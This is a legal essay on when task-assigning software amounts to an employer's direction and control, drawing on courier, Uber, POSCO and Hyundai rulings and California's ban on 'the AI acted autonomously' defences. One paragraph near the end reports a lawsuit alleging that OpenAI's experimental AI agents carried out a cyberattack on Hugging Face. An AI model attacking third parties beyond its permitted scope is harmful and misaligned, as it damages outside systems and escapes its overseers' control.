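# When assigning tasks through an AI system counts as directing and controlling a person

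## What courts mean by control, and what depends on it

Task-assigning software decides which person gets which job, or how that person is to do it. Ride-hailing and food-delivery companies, warehouses and freelancing websites all use it. Some of these systems follow a few fixed rules, while others learn from data. When a worker claims unpaid wages or somebody gets hurt, a court has to decide what the company behind the software owes. In most legal systems, much of the answer depends on control, meaning how far the company directs the work. Judges defined control long before such software existed, and their definitions vary by country.

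In January 2016 a French cyclist answered an online advertisement, registered as self-employed and signed a contract for services with Take Eat Easy, a company whose app connected restaurants, diners and couriers. The Cour de cassation (2018), France's highest court in labour matters, described the arrangement in its judgment on his case. Each week he could choose his shifts or choose not to work. When the app offered him a delivery, he had five minutes to accept before the offer went to another courier. He earned €7.50 per delivery. The app tracked his position in real time and added up the kilometres he rode. Couriers received one "strike" for refusing a delivery, cancelling a shift less than 48 hours ahead or being unable to repair a puncture, two for missing a booked shift, and three for insulting a customer. A courier with two strikes in a month lost his bonus, one with three was summoned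 to discuss his motivation, and one with four had his account deactivated.

On paper the cyclist ran a business, and the company owed him little beyond the agreed price of his deliveries. If the company controlled him in the legal sense, he was an employee. An employee has a right to sick pay and to the minimum wage for the hours he works, however few deliveries come in. The fourth strike becomes a dismissal, which a tribunal can review. If he breaks a leg on the job, workplace accident insurance covers him. If he knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian can usually sue the company, because employers, unlike people who hire independent contractors, are generally liable for harm their workers do on the job. *Systemrelevant 35*, an interview with the director of the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, a labour-law institute, explains that in Germany paid leave, social insurance and representation by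 a works council also depend on employee status. The French courier had a more basic problem, because Take Eat Easy had gone into liquidation and the liquidator had refused to enter his claims for the deliveries he had made.

Some countries have a middle category. *これまでの議論の整理（案）*, a 2026 draft by a study group at Japan's labour ministry (厚生労働省), compares the law of several countries, and two of its examples are relevant to couriers. British law has the "worker", a wider class than the "employee". Workers who are not employees get the minimum wage but cannot claim unfair dismissal. Uber's drivers won this status in 2021. German law has the "employee-like person". The statute on collective agreements defines this as someone who depends economically on one client, usually earning at least half of his income from it, and who needs protection as an employee does. Only a few employment provisions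 apply to him.

### Three disputes that turn on control

The courier's case was about status, meaning whether he was the company's employee or in business for himself. To decide that, the court looks at the whole relationship between one company and one worker.

In other cases the parties agree that the worker is an employee but dispute which company is the employer. For example, a client company may hire a contractor, and the client's system may then assign tasks to the contractor's staff. If the commands really come from the client, a court may treat it as the true employer. The court may also find that the two companies have engaged in labour dispatch, the supply of workers for another company to command, which many countries restrict. Because the court has to decide which company runs the work, the workers' degree of freedom matters less than whether the contractor has supervisors who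 actually direct them.

Injury claims also raise the question of whether a hirer owes a duty of care to a contractor's staff. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the hirer usually doesn't, but there is an exception for retained control, which can apply when the hirer has kept control over even one part of the contractor's work. If a client company makes a contractor's staff follow an on-screen checklist, that alone probably doesn't make the company their employer, but it may be enough to make the company liable for a dangerous step in the list.

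### The tests, and where their wording comes from

Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, ask whether the hiring party has a right to control the work. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) the US Supreme Court described this as "the hiring party's right to control the manner and means" of the work. Control over the result doesn't count, because every customer specifies a result. Somebody who orders an oak kitchen for June does not employ the carpenter. The right counts even if it is never used, so a company that never corrects a courier's route may still control him if the contract allows it to. American courts apply this test under the National Labor Relations Act, the federal statute on unions, although Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare records that opinion has shifted on how heavily a worker's chance of entrepreneurial profit should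 weigh. British courts treat control as one of three conditions for being an employee. The parties must also owe each other work and pay, and the other terms of the contract must be consistent with employment.

French courts speak of subordination. The Cour de cassation defined it in its *Société Générale* ruling of 13 November 1996 and repeated the definition in the courier's case. An employee works under the authority of an employer who has the power to give orders and directives, to check how the employee carries them out, and to punish breaches. The French verb for the second power, *contrôler*, means "to check" here, which is narrower than the English "control". Under the 1996 ruling, work within an organised service can also indicate subordination if the employer alone sets the conditions of the work.

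The Paris court of appeal applied this definition to the courier and found against him. It accepted that the strikes looked, at first sight, like an employer's power to punish, but reasoned that a man who could choose his days, or not work at all, could not be an employee. French law also presumes that a person registered as self-employed is not an employee, so the courier had to prove subordination. The Cour de cassation quashed the decision, holding that subordination followed from the appeal court's own findings that the app tracked the courier in real time and that the company could punish him. The court's *Note explicative relative à l’arrêt n°1737 du 28 novembre 2018* (2018) adds that the tracking showed the company did more than put restaurant, customer and courier in touch. It also restates an older rule that employment status depends on the conditions in which the person works, not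 on the contract's label or the parties' wishes.

The same definition of control can lead to different results. On 9 July 2025 the French Supreme Court held that Uber drivers had no employment contract, after rulings in 2023 and March 2025 had gone the other way, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *French Supreme Court's ruling on Uber drivers*. By then the app had changed, partly because of new transport legislation. Drivers could see the minimum fare and the distance before accepting a ride, turn the ride down, and choose their own route.

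Section 611a of the German Civil Code, in force since April 2017, defines an employee as someone who owes work "subject to instructions and determined by others", in personal dependence. According to the text in gesetze.legal's *§ 611a BGB*, the instructions may concern the content, manner, time and place of the work, and a person is subject to them if he is not essentially free to shape his activity and choose his hours. The degree of dependence required varies with the kind of work. A court must weigh all the circumstances, and if the parties' actual practice shows employment, the contract's label is irrelevant. The phrase "determined by others" matters where software is involved because it can cover someone who receives no direct orders but works to a pattern the company designed.

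The Federal Labour Court relied on that breadth in December 2020, in the case of a man who did a long series of tiny jobs through an app, checking on goods for sale in shops and petrol stations. According to the headnote in the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Arbeitnehmerstatus eines Crowdworkers* (2020), a run of such "microjobs" under a framework agreement can amount to employment. In the English version in *BAG*, a note by the law firm ADVANT Beiten, the conditions are that the worker must do the jobs in person, that they are simple, that the company prescribes how to do them, and that it controls how jobs are awarded through the platform. The framework agreement did not oblige the man to accept any jobs. Heinrich Kiel, a presiding judge at the court, concedes in lecture slides that the agreement by itself spoke against employment, but the way the work was done in practice counted in the worker's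 favour. Kiel calls the app an instrument of outside control.

German and Japanese commentators disagree about how new the ruling was. The law professor Gregor Thüsing (2021) wrote in *Der „gelenkte“ Arbeitnehmer* ("the 'steered' employee") that the court had redefined the employee, with explosive consequences. A member of the Japanese study group, quoted in the draft from 厚生労働省, thinks that personal dependence is still the test and that the court only looked closely at how the app's incentives affected the man's freedom to log off. The statute supports the second reading, since it already contained the words "determined by others". Thüsing still has a point about the effect, because a company that gives no orders can now be found to be an employer because of how it programmed its rewards.

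EU law has its own concept of a worker for purposes such as free movement and working time. Under the definition from *Lawrie-Blum* (1986), as set out in Oxford University Press' *Overview*, a textbook chart, a worker is somebody who, over a certain period, does economically useful work "for and under the direction of another person" and gets paid for it. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice applied the concept to a courier for the parcel company Yodel. The law firm Stone King highlights the Court's holding that a person whom national law calls an independent contractor may still be an employee under EU law. However, *Addressing platform workers' employment misclassification* (Todolí-Signes and Giacumacatos, 2025), a study for the European Labour Authority, notes that the Court also treated a contractual right to send a substitute, or to work for several companies, as a possible sign of self-employment.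 The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes "direction and control" the trigger for a presumption of employment.

Two American tests give control less weight. One, the economic reality test, applies under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, which covers more people than the union statute does. Its wording goes back to *Bartels v. Birmingham* (1947), a social security case in which the Supreme Court said that employees are those who "as a matter of economic reality are dependent upon the business" they serve. Courts consider control alongside factors such as the worker's investment, his chance of profit or loss, and how long the arrangement lasts. A courier whom nobody supervises can still count as an employee if he has no business of his own. The test has been stable, but official guidance on how to apply it has changed. Japan's Ministry of Health,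 Labour and Welfare notes that the Labor Department adopted a broad reading by regulation under President Biden and stopped applying it after the change of government in 2025.

The ABC test, which California and some other states use, reverses the burden of proof by presuming employment unless the hirer proves three things: (A) that the worker is free from its control and direction, (B) that the work lies outside the usual course of its business, and (C) that the worker customarily runs an independent trade of the same kind. A delivery company would struggle with B however little its app controlled couriers, since it would have to show that delivering is not its usual business. The presumption is broad enough to cover people who really are independent, so California exempts 109 lines of work. Proposition 22, a ballot measure, also classes drivers and couriers who work through apps as independent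 contractors if the platform meets conditions such as a pay floor.

The burden of proof can therefore matter as much as the definition. The Take Eat Easy courier had to overturn a presumption that he was self-employed. On the same facts, an ABC test would have presumed he was an employee and required the company to prove otherwise.

### What the software does

Software that assigns tasks can also set pay and monitor, evaluate and discipline workers, as a manager does. This practice is usually called algorithmic management, a term that Skylar Wu's *The New Architecture of Control* traces to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues.

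The software first allocates work by matching a job to a person by skill, place, availability or past behaviour, and it often attaches a deadline and step-by-step instructions. Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the simplest version, which sends a request to a worker within a mile of the client. Pricing may be a flat rate, as in the courier's case, or vary with forecasts of demand, weather and traffic. Monitoring tracks a courier's location and can record a desk worker's screen and keystrokes. The software combines customers' scores, completion rates and response times into a rating. Sanctions range from fewer or worse-paid offers to warnings and deactivation. The functions affect one another, since a poor rating can determine which offers a worker sees next.

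A platform's functions do not all count equally in deciding employment status. In Eurofound's view, matching clients with workers is what any broker does and is compatible with self-employment. But it sees a platform that gives instructions, assigns tasks, tracks people's location and sets performance standards as essentially acting as an employer.

None of this needs advanced AI. The strikes were a tally with fixed thresholds, which a clerk could have kept on paper. Wu argues that the difference between fixed rules and machine learning is unimportant for control over labour, because a worker loses work whether a system hides jobs from him when his acceptance rate falls below a threshold or learns to show him fewer. That seems right about control, but the difference matters once a worker has to prove why he lost the work. A programmer can read a fixed rule, while even the developers of a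 learned system may be unable to explain one of its decisions.

The best recent European figures on how common this is come from a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority. It covered 3,830 people in 15 member states, according to the full report, Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* (2026). All of them work entirely online, in jobs such as programming, translation and teaching, so the survey leaves out couriers and drivers. It also used a convenience sample, meaning whoever the researchers could reach, and aimed for 300 to 500 people per country.

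Within that group tracking is the norm. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), 78% of respondents report software that logs their time, 67% report monitoring of their messages and other communications, and 53% report monitoring of their screens. Between 71% and 76% work under points or ratings. About a third face no sanction for weak performance, more than 40% get warnings, and 20–27% use platforms that suspend or remove people at once. Eurofound sorts the respondents into four groups:

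| Type of management | Share of respondents | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive control | 43% | Heavy tracking, rankings, little choice of task, sanctions |
| Gamified assignment | 29% | Moderate tracking, strong rankings, little choice of task |
| Freelance surveillance | 14% | Free choice of task, close tracking during it |
| Low control | 14% | Little tracking, free choice of task |

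The survey used a convenience sample, so its percentages describe only the people who answered and don't support Eurofound's claim that it shows most online platform workers in Europe under extensive surveillance. Comparisons within the sample are more useful, though the sampling can distort them too. Respondents aged 50 to 65 report less tracking than younger ones (38% against 57% for screens), possibly because an established reputation lets them choose less intrusive platforms. More surprisingly, over half of the software developers are under comprehensive control and only 10% under low control, although people usually assume that software manages routine work best.

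### Definitions that assume a human supervisor

Judges framed these tests with a foreman in mind, somebody who tells a worker what to do, watches him do it and disciplines him if he does it badly. At Take Eat Easy, nobody filled that role. Couriers rarely had contact with the company's staff, and only by telephone. The app suggested routes without imposing them, and the Paris court of appeal read the courier guide as common-sense advice rather than orders. Delivery offers lapsed after five minutes, but they resembled orders because a courier who refused one received a strike.

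Most European courts have stretched the old definitions of control to cover platform work. Todolí-Signes and Giacumacatos, who reviewed national rulings, found that judges treated customer ratings and algorithmic scores as supervision where a low score led to fewer jobs or a closed account. Judges have also reasoned that if every delivery is alike, somebody must be directing the workers through the design of the app. The same review found courts giving less weight to explicit instructions and timetables, and more to signs that the worker is part of the platform's organisation. The platform picks the worker, handles the client's payment and owns the digital infrastructure, compared with which the worker's bicycle is a minor tool.

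Sweden's highest labour court and Hungary's supreme court, however, ruled against food couriers. Eurofound attributes these rulings to the couriers' apparent autonomy, the lack of direct hierarchical control, and a distinction between coordinating people and subordinating them. That distinction is a serious one, because a train timetable coordinates passengers without making them employees, and some apps may also do no more than coordinate people.

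Subordination and control, as courts usually interpret them, fit skilled online work worst, and Todolí-Signes and Giacumacatos think they do not suit it. Yet according to Eurofound's figures, software developers are among the most closely managed people on these platforms.

Incentives are even harder to classify, because they involve neither an order nor, strictly, a punishment. A member of the Japanese study group observed that using money to steer people can count as personal dependence, which belongs to the control tests, or as economic dependence, which several of those tests leave out. A bonus for riding on a wet Friday evening may be an offer the courier is free to ignore, or it may have the same effect as a foreman's order. The 1996 and 1992 definitions include no test for distinguishing the two.

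## Whose instruction it is when software gives it

No manager at Take Eat Easy handed out the strikes, yet the Cour de cassation counted them as the company's power to punish. The judges moved from what the app did to what the company did without arguing for the step, and in most cases nobody objects. The step still depends on an argument, and companies have disputed several parts of it:

1. Software is not a legal person and cannot owe anybody anything, so its instructions belong either to somebody else or to nobody.
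2. The deployer, meaning the company that puts the system to use for its own purposes, chooses the system's goals, the data it works from and the limits on what it may do.
3. The deployer benefits from the output, and can change the system or switch it off.
4. The instruction is therefore the deployer's.

This conclusion settles only whose instruction it is. A judge still has to decide whether a message was an instruction or a suggestion, and whether such instructions are enough to establish employment or retained control.

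*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, describes a dispute over what Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022. The chatbot said he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to ask before flying. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, because a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot. Moffatt was a customer, not a worker, but the tribunal's reason doesn't depend on that. When a courier app shows a rider where to be at 12.15, the message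 is the delivery company's for the same reason.

American contract law takes a similar approach. The law firm Baker McKenzie says in a June 2026 briefing that under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract made by a computer program with no human looking on can bind a company if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress left the courts to decide when that is so. The deployer therefore isn't automatically responsible just because the software can't be. Responsibility depends on who chose the system's goals and limits, who benefits, and who can change it.

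Those facts can point to more than one company. A small courier firm, for example, may rent its dispatch software from a vendor that wrote all the rules. In *Algorithmic Subordination as a Novel Criterion for Determining Employee Status*, Tomaszewska (2026) proposes that courts ask who designs or dictates the rules, who benefits from them and can amend them, and who can grant a remedy. Where two companies share that power, she would let courts treat both as employers, so that a worker can get an explanation and a human review from whoever can change the system. That is sensible, but the courier firm remains responsible, because it requires its riders to follow the app and can cancel the subscription.

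### "We only match buyers and sellers"

A platform can accept all this and still deny that it instructs anyone. It can argue that the passenger wants a ride, the driver wants a fare, and the software passes messages between them. If that is right, the instruction to collect somebody from the station comes from the passenger.

The best-known answer is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017). In 2014 an association of Barcelona taxi drivers sued Uber for unfair competition because Uber's drivers, non-professionals using their own cars, had no taxi licences. The Spanish court needed to know what kind of service Uber was selling. If it was an "information society service" (roughly, a paid service supplied online at the customer's request), the judges thought Uber's conduct could not count as unfair. If it was a transport service,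 Spain could regulate it.

The Court concluded that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers was one part of a larger service whose main component was transport. It accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a separate service from driving, and that an app that transmits bookings would normally count as an information society service. But Uber also selected the drivers and supplied an app without which they would not have offered rides and passengers would not have taken them. It also had "decisive influence over the conditions" of the service. Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected the passenger's money before paying the driver a part of it, had some control over the quality of the cars and the conduct of the drivers, and could exclude a driver.

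The case was about licences, and the Court did not ask whether the drivers were workers. Its standard, decisive influence, is also looser than an employment test. A fast-food chain has decisive influence over its franchisees' menus and kitchens and can expel them, yet a franchisee who runs his own restaurant is normally in business for himself. The Court also relied partly on the fact that the drivers would not have been carrying passengers without Uber. In 2020 it reached the opposite result for Star Taxi, a Romanian app that put passengers in touch with licensed taxi drivers.

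The Court's method is the part of the judgment that carries over to employment disputes. It looked at what Uber decided and gave no weight to Uber's description of itself as a technological platform. Tomaszewska concedes that the judgment falls outside labour law but finds its analysis of control instructive. A company that fixes the price and decides who may stay on the app can't plausibly say that it only relays customers' wishes, because the offer on the driver's screen contains terms that no customer chose.

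The objection holds for a company that only matches people. If a website lets a translator set her own rate and negotiate deadlines with clients, her instructions come from the clients. The site still makes some choices. According to Eurofound, the software on such platforms often shows a client only the candidates it has selected as suitable. A translator may lose work if the software leaves her out, but that isn't an instruction about how to translate.

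### Customers who do the supervising

A company may admit that it sets the terms and still say that it supervises nobody. It can argue that no manager watches the work, and that passengers and diners judge the driver through star ratings, which the company only collects.

Suppose a hotel guest complains at reception that her room was dirty, and the manager takes the cleaner off the rota. The guest supplied information, and the manager made the decision about the cleaner. Ratings work the same way, so it matters who acts on them. If a site displays reviews to help householders choose a plumber, a plumber with bad reviews loses work because customers avoid him. If the company itself uses the score to decide who gets the next job or whose account to close, it is managing workers. The UK Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Uber v Aslam* (2021), where Uber used passengers' ratings as an internal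 tool for managing performance.

In the second situation, the passenger doesn't know what effect her stars will have. She may give three because the car smelled of smoke, but her stars are only one part of the driver's rating. The company decides the rest, including how much one bad evening counts and the score at which a driver loses his account.

Tomaszewska counts customer ratings as a sign of subordination when they have "material consequences for access to work or pay". Read literally, this test would include the plumber, because his reviews affect his income. The test works better if it covers only consequences that the company itself imposes.

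Some systems both give information and make decisions. A freelancing site may show clients each designer's rating and also list designers in order of rating, so that low-rated designers appear on the ninth page. The site chooses that order, although many clients would sort the list that way themselves. The ranking is probably still information as long as clients can sort the list differently and reach everybody on it. Once the site hides designers below a certain score, it is making the decision for the clients.

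### Instructions that nobody chose

The most difficult objection concerns systems that learn. Suppose a delivery company trains its software to cut delivery times, and the software learns to give new riders two orders at once. No programmer wrote that rule and no manager approved it. The company chose the goal but can say it never chose this instruction.

Companies are already responsible for many orders their directors never chose. A supermarket's board doesn't know what the night supervisor in one branch tells the shelf-stackers, but her orders are the supermarket's because it gave her the authority to issue them. Baker McKenzie's lawyers would similarly ask, for example, what permissions, instructions and system access a company gave an AI agent. Unlike software, a supervisor can refuse an unlawful order, and an injured worker may be able to sue her. If a company could disown the instructions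 its software gives, nobody would be responsible for them, and it could avoid responsibility whenever it liked by replacing supervisors with a learning system.

The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl argues in *What If Your Boss Was an Algorithm* (2019) that the probabilistic patterns in machine learning differ fundamentally from the management structures around which legislators and courts built employment law. This difference makes instructions harder to explain and may make carelessness harder to prove, but the instructions can still be attributed to the company. The common-law test requires only a right to control, and a company that can retrain its software or take it out of service has that right.

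California has dealt with part of this objection by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which came into force on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff blames for harm may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore covers both vendors and deployers. The section defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. A fixed tally like the strikes probably falls outside that definition, but nobody could seriously claim that a tally acted on its own.

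The final text of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, along with any other defence. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims. While the bill was before the Senate, the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to those points. Senators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify that such evidence is allowed.

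Suppose a warehouse company's software learns that orders leave faster if pickers lift the heaviest boxes late in the shift, and a picker employed by a contractor injures her back. If she sues the warehouse company, California law bars it from arguing that the system chose the loads by itself. The company can still argue that she hurt her back moving house, that the vendor was partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the result. That last argument is close to the banned one, and judges will have to separate them. A sensible approach would be to let the company show that it tested and monitored the software and that a careful company would still not have expected this behaviour, but not to accept the software's having made the decision as a defence in itself.

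The section only removes an excuse. It doesn't make the deployer the author of an instruction or change the tests for employment. Its backers also weren't thinking mainly of work. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, refers to chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm, although several unions also supported the bill.

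The rule was also a precaution, since the Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument. No court is known to have applied the section in its first eleven months. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack by the company's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General of California's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Section 1714.46 would matter only if OpenAI blamed the agents' autonomy. The Attorney General anticipates that argument, dismissing talk of "rogue" AI and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Those agents weren't managing anybody's work, but the case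 for attribution rests on the same reasoning, that a company that sets a system's limits is responsible for what the system does within them and for setting them badly.

### Is "algorithmic subordination" a new test?

Labour lawyers rarely dispute that a platform's software acts for the platform. They disagree about whether control through software needs its own legal criterion, which some call "algorithmic subordination", or whether the existing criterion covers it.

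Tomaszewska, a labour lawyer at the University of Gdańsk, argues for recognising it. She lists six indicators that a court or labour inspector could look for:

- the software allocates tasks and penalises refusals
- the company sets the pay
- workers have to be in certain places or available at certain times
- scores or ratings affect access to work
- the system issues warnings or deactivates accounts
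- workers can't find out how the system reaches its decisions

Several of these together, with little sign that the worker runs a business, should support a finding of subordination unless the company proves that the worker is really independent. She replies to those who call the software a neutral tool that widens a professional's choices that some workers may well benefit from it, but a court should ask whether the system limits a person's practical freedom as a manager would.

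Merle Erikson takes the opposite view in her blog post *Does Algorithmic Management Require a Revision of the Criteria*. She argues that software which distributes tasks, ranks workers and closes accounts does what managers have always done, so the worker is under the company's management and control in the ordinary sense. Some European countries have written special criteria for platforms, but she thinks these only describe how a platform organises work and add nothing new in substance. She also points out that the EU included such a list in its 2021 proposal for the Platform Work Directive but dropped it from the final 2024 text. Tomaszewska writes as if the Directive's presumption of employment still depended on specified indicators, which fits the proposal better than the adopted law.

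Tomaszewska holds that subordination in EU law was never limited to spoken commands, and five of her six indicators describe things a strict foreman could do. Only the last, the worker's ignorance of how the system works, is new. It is a doubtful sign of control, because a courier can know every rule and still be tightly controlled, and a freelancer can work as she likes without knowing how a website ranks her. Secrecy matters more as a reason to make the company disclose its rules than as evidence that the company gives orders.

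Gramano (2024), in *Nothing, Yet Everything New Under the Sun*, takes a position between them. She thinks subordination survives in a "remodeled" form, and she separates two employer powers. Directive power determines how a person does the work. Organisational power determines the setting, including how the company arranges and coordinates the stages of production. She compares the first to directing an actor and the second to designing the stage and writing the plot. A modern employer may not direct how a person works, but Gramano would still count its organisational power as enough for subordination. She adds that courts which weigh many factors have always looked for organisational power. In 2021, an Amsterdam court used the phrase "modern relationship of authority", which suggests a similar idea.

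Gramano's account explains the German microjobs ruling well, since that company controlled the man mainly through how it awarded jobs. It is harder to say where organisational power stops. A street market's operator decides where each stall stands, when trading starts and which goods are allowed, yet the stallholders are still in business for themselves. The Swedish and Hungarian courts that ruled against food couriers had the same concern when they distinguished coordination from subordination. Her answer is that an employee works inside an organisation that somebody else owns and controls. That excludes the stallholder, who has his own stock and customers, but only by considering his business as well as the market's rules.

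Adams-Prassl sees little that is legally new in platform work itself. In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that some employers have long disguised their workforce as self-employed, and that the new part was how tightly apps could control people. The decided cases support him and Erikson on the typical courier. The French court, for example, needed only its 1996 definition to rule for the Take Eat Easy courier. The old definitions help less with companies that steer people through incentives or system design and never penalise a refusal. Gramano's shift to organisational power would change the results for those companies.

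A lot of money can depend on which side is right. When judges apply an existing test, they rule on work already done, so a courier who wins can claim years of unpaid wages. A legislature that creates a new criterion normally applies it only to future work.

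## Information or order: software that directs another company's workers

The cases so far involved a worker and one company, but often there are two companies. A steelmaker hires a contractor to move its coils, the contractor employs the crane drivers, and the steelmaker's computer system shows each driver which coil to lift next. The drivers say the steelmaker is their real employer because it commands them through its system, while the steelmaker says the system only passes on information.

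### Why a client may not command a contractor's staff

A company that wants clean floors can employ cleaners or pay a cleaning contractor. Many countries object when the contractor supplies people and the client runs them like its own staff. Spain's rules against this go back to when middlemen recruited gangs of labourers and hired them out. The Valencia law professor Esteve-Segarra (2025) gives three reasons for the rules in *Tres razones para volver a un tema clásico*: workers may not know which company owes them what, they usually have worse pay and conditions, and they find it harder to organise or go to court.

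Since 1994, Spain has allowed licensed temporary work agencies to supply workers, and these agencies must now pay them what the client would pay its own staff. Contractors don't have that obligation, and companies turned to them as the rules for agencies became stricter. South Korea is stricter than Spain, allowing companies to use dispatched workers for up to two years and barring manufacturers from using them in direct production.

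A client that breaks these rules can become the workers' employer. In Korea it must hire them directly, and it may owe them the difference between the contractor's wages and its own. In Spain the workers gain the right to a permanent job, both companies become liable for wages and social security, and a deliberate scheme can be a crime. German law automatically creates an employment contract with the client if the contractor had no licence to supply workers. Since October 2015 Japan's Worker Dispatch Act has treated the client as having offered the workers jobs on their existing terms, but in cases of sham contracting this applies only if the client meant to evade the law.

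A client may still tell a contractor what it wants. Traditionally, the client spoke to the contractor's foreman, who decided which workers would do the job and how. Software can bypass the foreman by sending each job from the client's system straight to the screen of the worker who will do it.

### The screens at POSCO

POSCO, a Korean steelmaker, runs two large steelworks at Pohang and Gwangyang. *"Rush to Join Union" Democratic Labor Union Smiles at POSCO Direct Employment*, by the newspaper reporter Gong, reports that about 18,000 people worked there for roughly 100 contractors in 2022. In 2011 some contractors' workers sued, claiming that POSCO was really in charge of their work. On 28 July 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the workers in the first two lawsuits, brought by 15 and 44 people. These workers moved coils and rolls by crane and supported maintenance.

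Much of the argument concerned POSCO's manufacturing execution system (MES), a type of factory software that tracks each product through production and shows which step comes next. The Korea Employers Federation complained that the court had treated the MES as a binding work instruction, when in the federation's view it shares information to make the work safer and more efficient. The federation added that nobody in Germany or Japan thinks a factory with an MES can't use contractors.

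This reply is partly right. Whoever moves the coils needs to know which coil is due and where it should go, and a contractor who got the same details by telephone would only be receiving a customer's order. The reply fails if the crane driver has no choice about what to do with the information. When the screen shows one coil and one bay, and he can't move another coil first, the message is as much an instruction as one from a foreman.

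The Supreme Court ruled on the subject again on 16 April 2026, and Asia Economy's *Supreme Court Rules "In-House Subcontractors Are Also POSCO Employees"* reports that 215 more workers won. They berthed ships, unloaded and blended raw materials, looked after the ladles that carry molten steel, and maintained rolls. The judges relied on findings that the contractors worked to POSCO's standards and technical guidelines, and that POSCO also sent specific instructions through the MES and a messaging service when it needed to. The second finding considerably weakens the employers' reply, because a company that only shares production data has no need to message another company's workers about particular jobs.

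Workers who packed cold-rolled steel fared differently. They lost at trial and won on appeal, but the Supreme Court sent their claim back to the lower court. It found it hard to conclude that POSCO directly supervised them, because they had specialised skills and could adjust their own workload. If they set their own pace, POSCO's software was probably not setting it for them.

Even so, a packer's freedom doesn't show that his contractor runs the work. Esteve-Segarra would look at whether the contractor has technical autonomy, meaning its own capacity to organise the work. She gives packing, labelling and stacking goods on the client's premises as an example of work that may be too closely tied to the client's production to separate the two companies' activities. Her approach might have helped the POSCO packers, because the Korean judges asked how much POSCO directed, and under that test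 a skilled worker whom neither company directs remains with the contractor.

The lawsuits have been so slow that one worker reached retirement age during the proceedings, and the court dismissed his claim in 2026 because he no longer had anything to gain from a job at POSCO. The company has announced that it will directly employ about 7,000 workers employed by its contractors, a plan the union calls unilateral.

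The Federation of Korean Industries raised a different objection in 2022, arguing that companies turn to contractors because Korea, unlike Britain and the United States, prohibits dispatch in manufacturing. That is an argument for changing the statute. If POSCO could have hired crane drivers from an agency and directed them openly, nobody would have had to decide whether its screens showed them information or orders.

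### Parking cars for Hyundai

By contrast, the Supreme Court ruled in a case against Hyundai Motor that 27 workers had not been illegally dispatched, according to Asia Economy's *Supreme Court Rules "Workers of Export Vehicle Transport Partner Not Illegal Dispatched"*. The workers drove finished cars from the final inspection area at the Ulsan plant to a storage yard and parked them by country and model. A handheld device gave them information about each car. They drove the car to the designated area and used the device to send the car's position to Hyundai. The contractor changed several times, but each new one took over the same people doing the same work.

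The trial court found that Hyundai was in charge. The contractor's president and manager attended a meeting of Hyundai's export department every morning, where they received instructions and cautions. The drivers had safety training alongside Hyundai's staff, and their bonuses followed Hyundai's wage negotiations. The contractor hired and disciplined the drivers and kept their attendance records, but the court thought the contractor did some of this on Hyundai's behalf.

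The appeal court reversed the decision. It considered parking separate from production and so standardised that it needed no particular method or manual. It found that using a handheld device did not imply work instructions, that nothing suggested an automated system had replaced human commands, and that the contractor managed its own staff. The Supreme Court found no legal error in this.

The appeal court evidently accepted that a system could replace a foreman's commands, but found that these workers hadn't proved that this one did. Its reasoning about whether the client prescribed a method is less convincing. A driver who is assigned a car and a parking area doesn't need to be told how to park. In a job that simple, the destination may be the only thing left to command, so the client usually won't have prescribed a method. The better defence of the ruling is that a destination is part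 of what any customer orders, as when someone hiring a removal firm tells it which house to drive to.

### From Santander to DHL

Within a few years, Spanish courts have moved from asking what equipment a contractor owns to asking who directs its workers. The Supreme Court's judgment of 23 May 2023 against Banco Santander mostly follows the older approach. The bank used 183 employees of another company in its group, Santander Operaciones, to sell to and serve customers, largely by telephone. According to Simancas Méndez (2023), in *Uso de algoritmos por empresa principal para control de personas trabajadoras*, they worked in the bank's buildings, with its computers, contact-centre software and procedures. The bank had also commissioned a tool that scored the quality of their calls, and the scores were used in each employee's evaluation and in targets that the bank set.

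The judges' main finding was that Santander Operaciones had contributed nothing except the workers and a few middle managers who passed messages to the bank. A contractor that brought its own equipment might have done better. Simancas Méndez, a lawyer for the trade union UGT, singles out the scoring tool as a sign of unlawful supply, but it was one of a dozen facts, and the bank would almost certainly still have lost without it.

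The European Court of Justice weakened that hope in October 2024. In the Omnitel case, named after a contractor, the client was Microsoft's Spanish subsidiary. A former intern there went on to help Microsoft's customers remotely while three contractors employed her in turn. She used a Microsoft laptop in her last contract, was in frequent contact with two Microsoft managers and went to Microsoft's offices once a week. The contractor managed her payroll, hours and holidays, and its administrator received a monthly report on her work.

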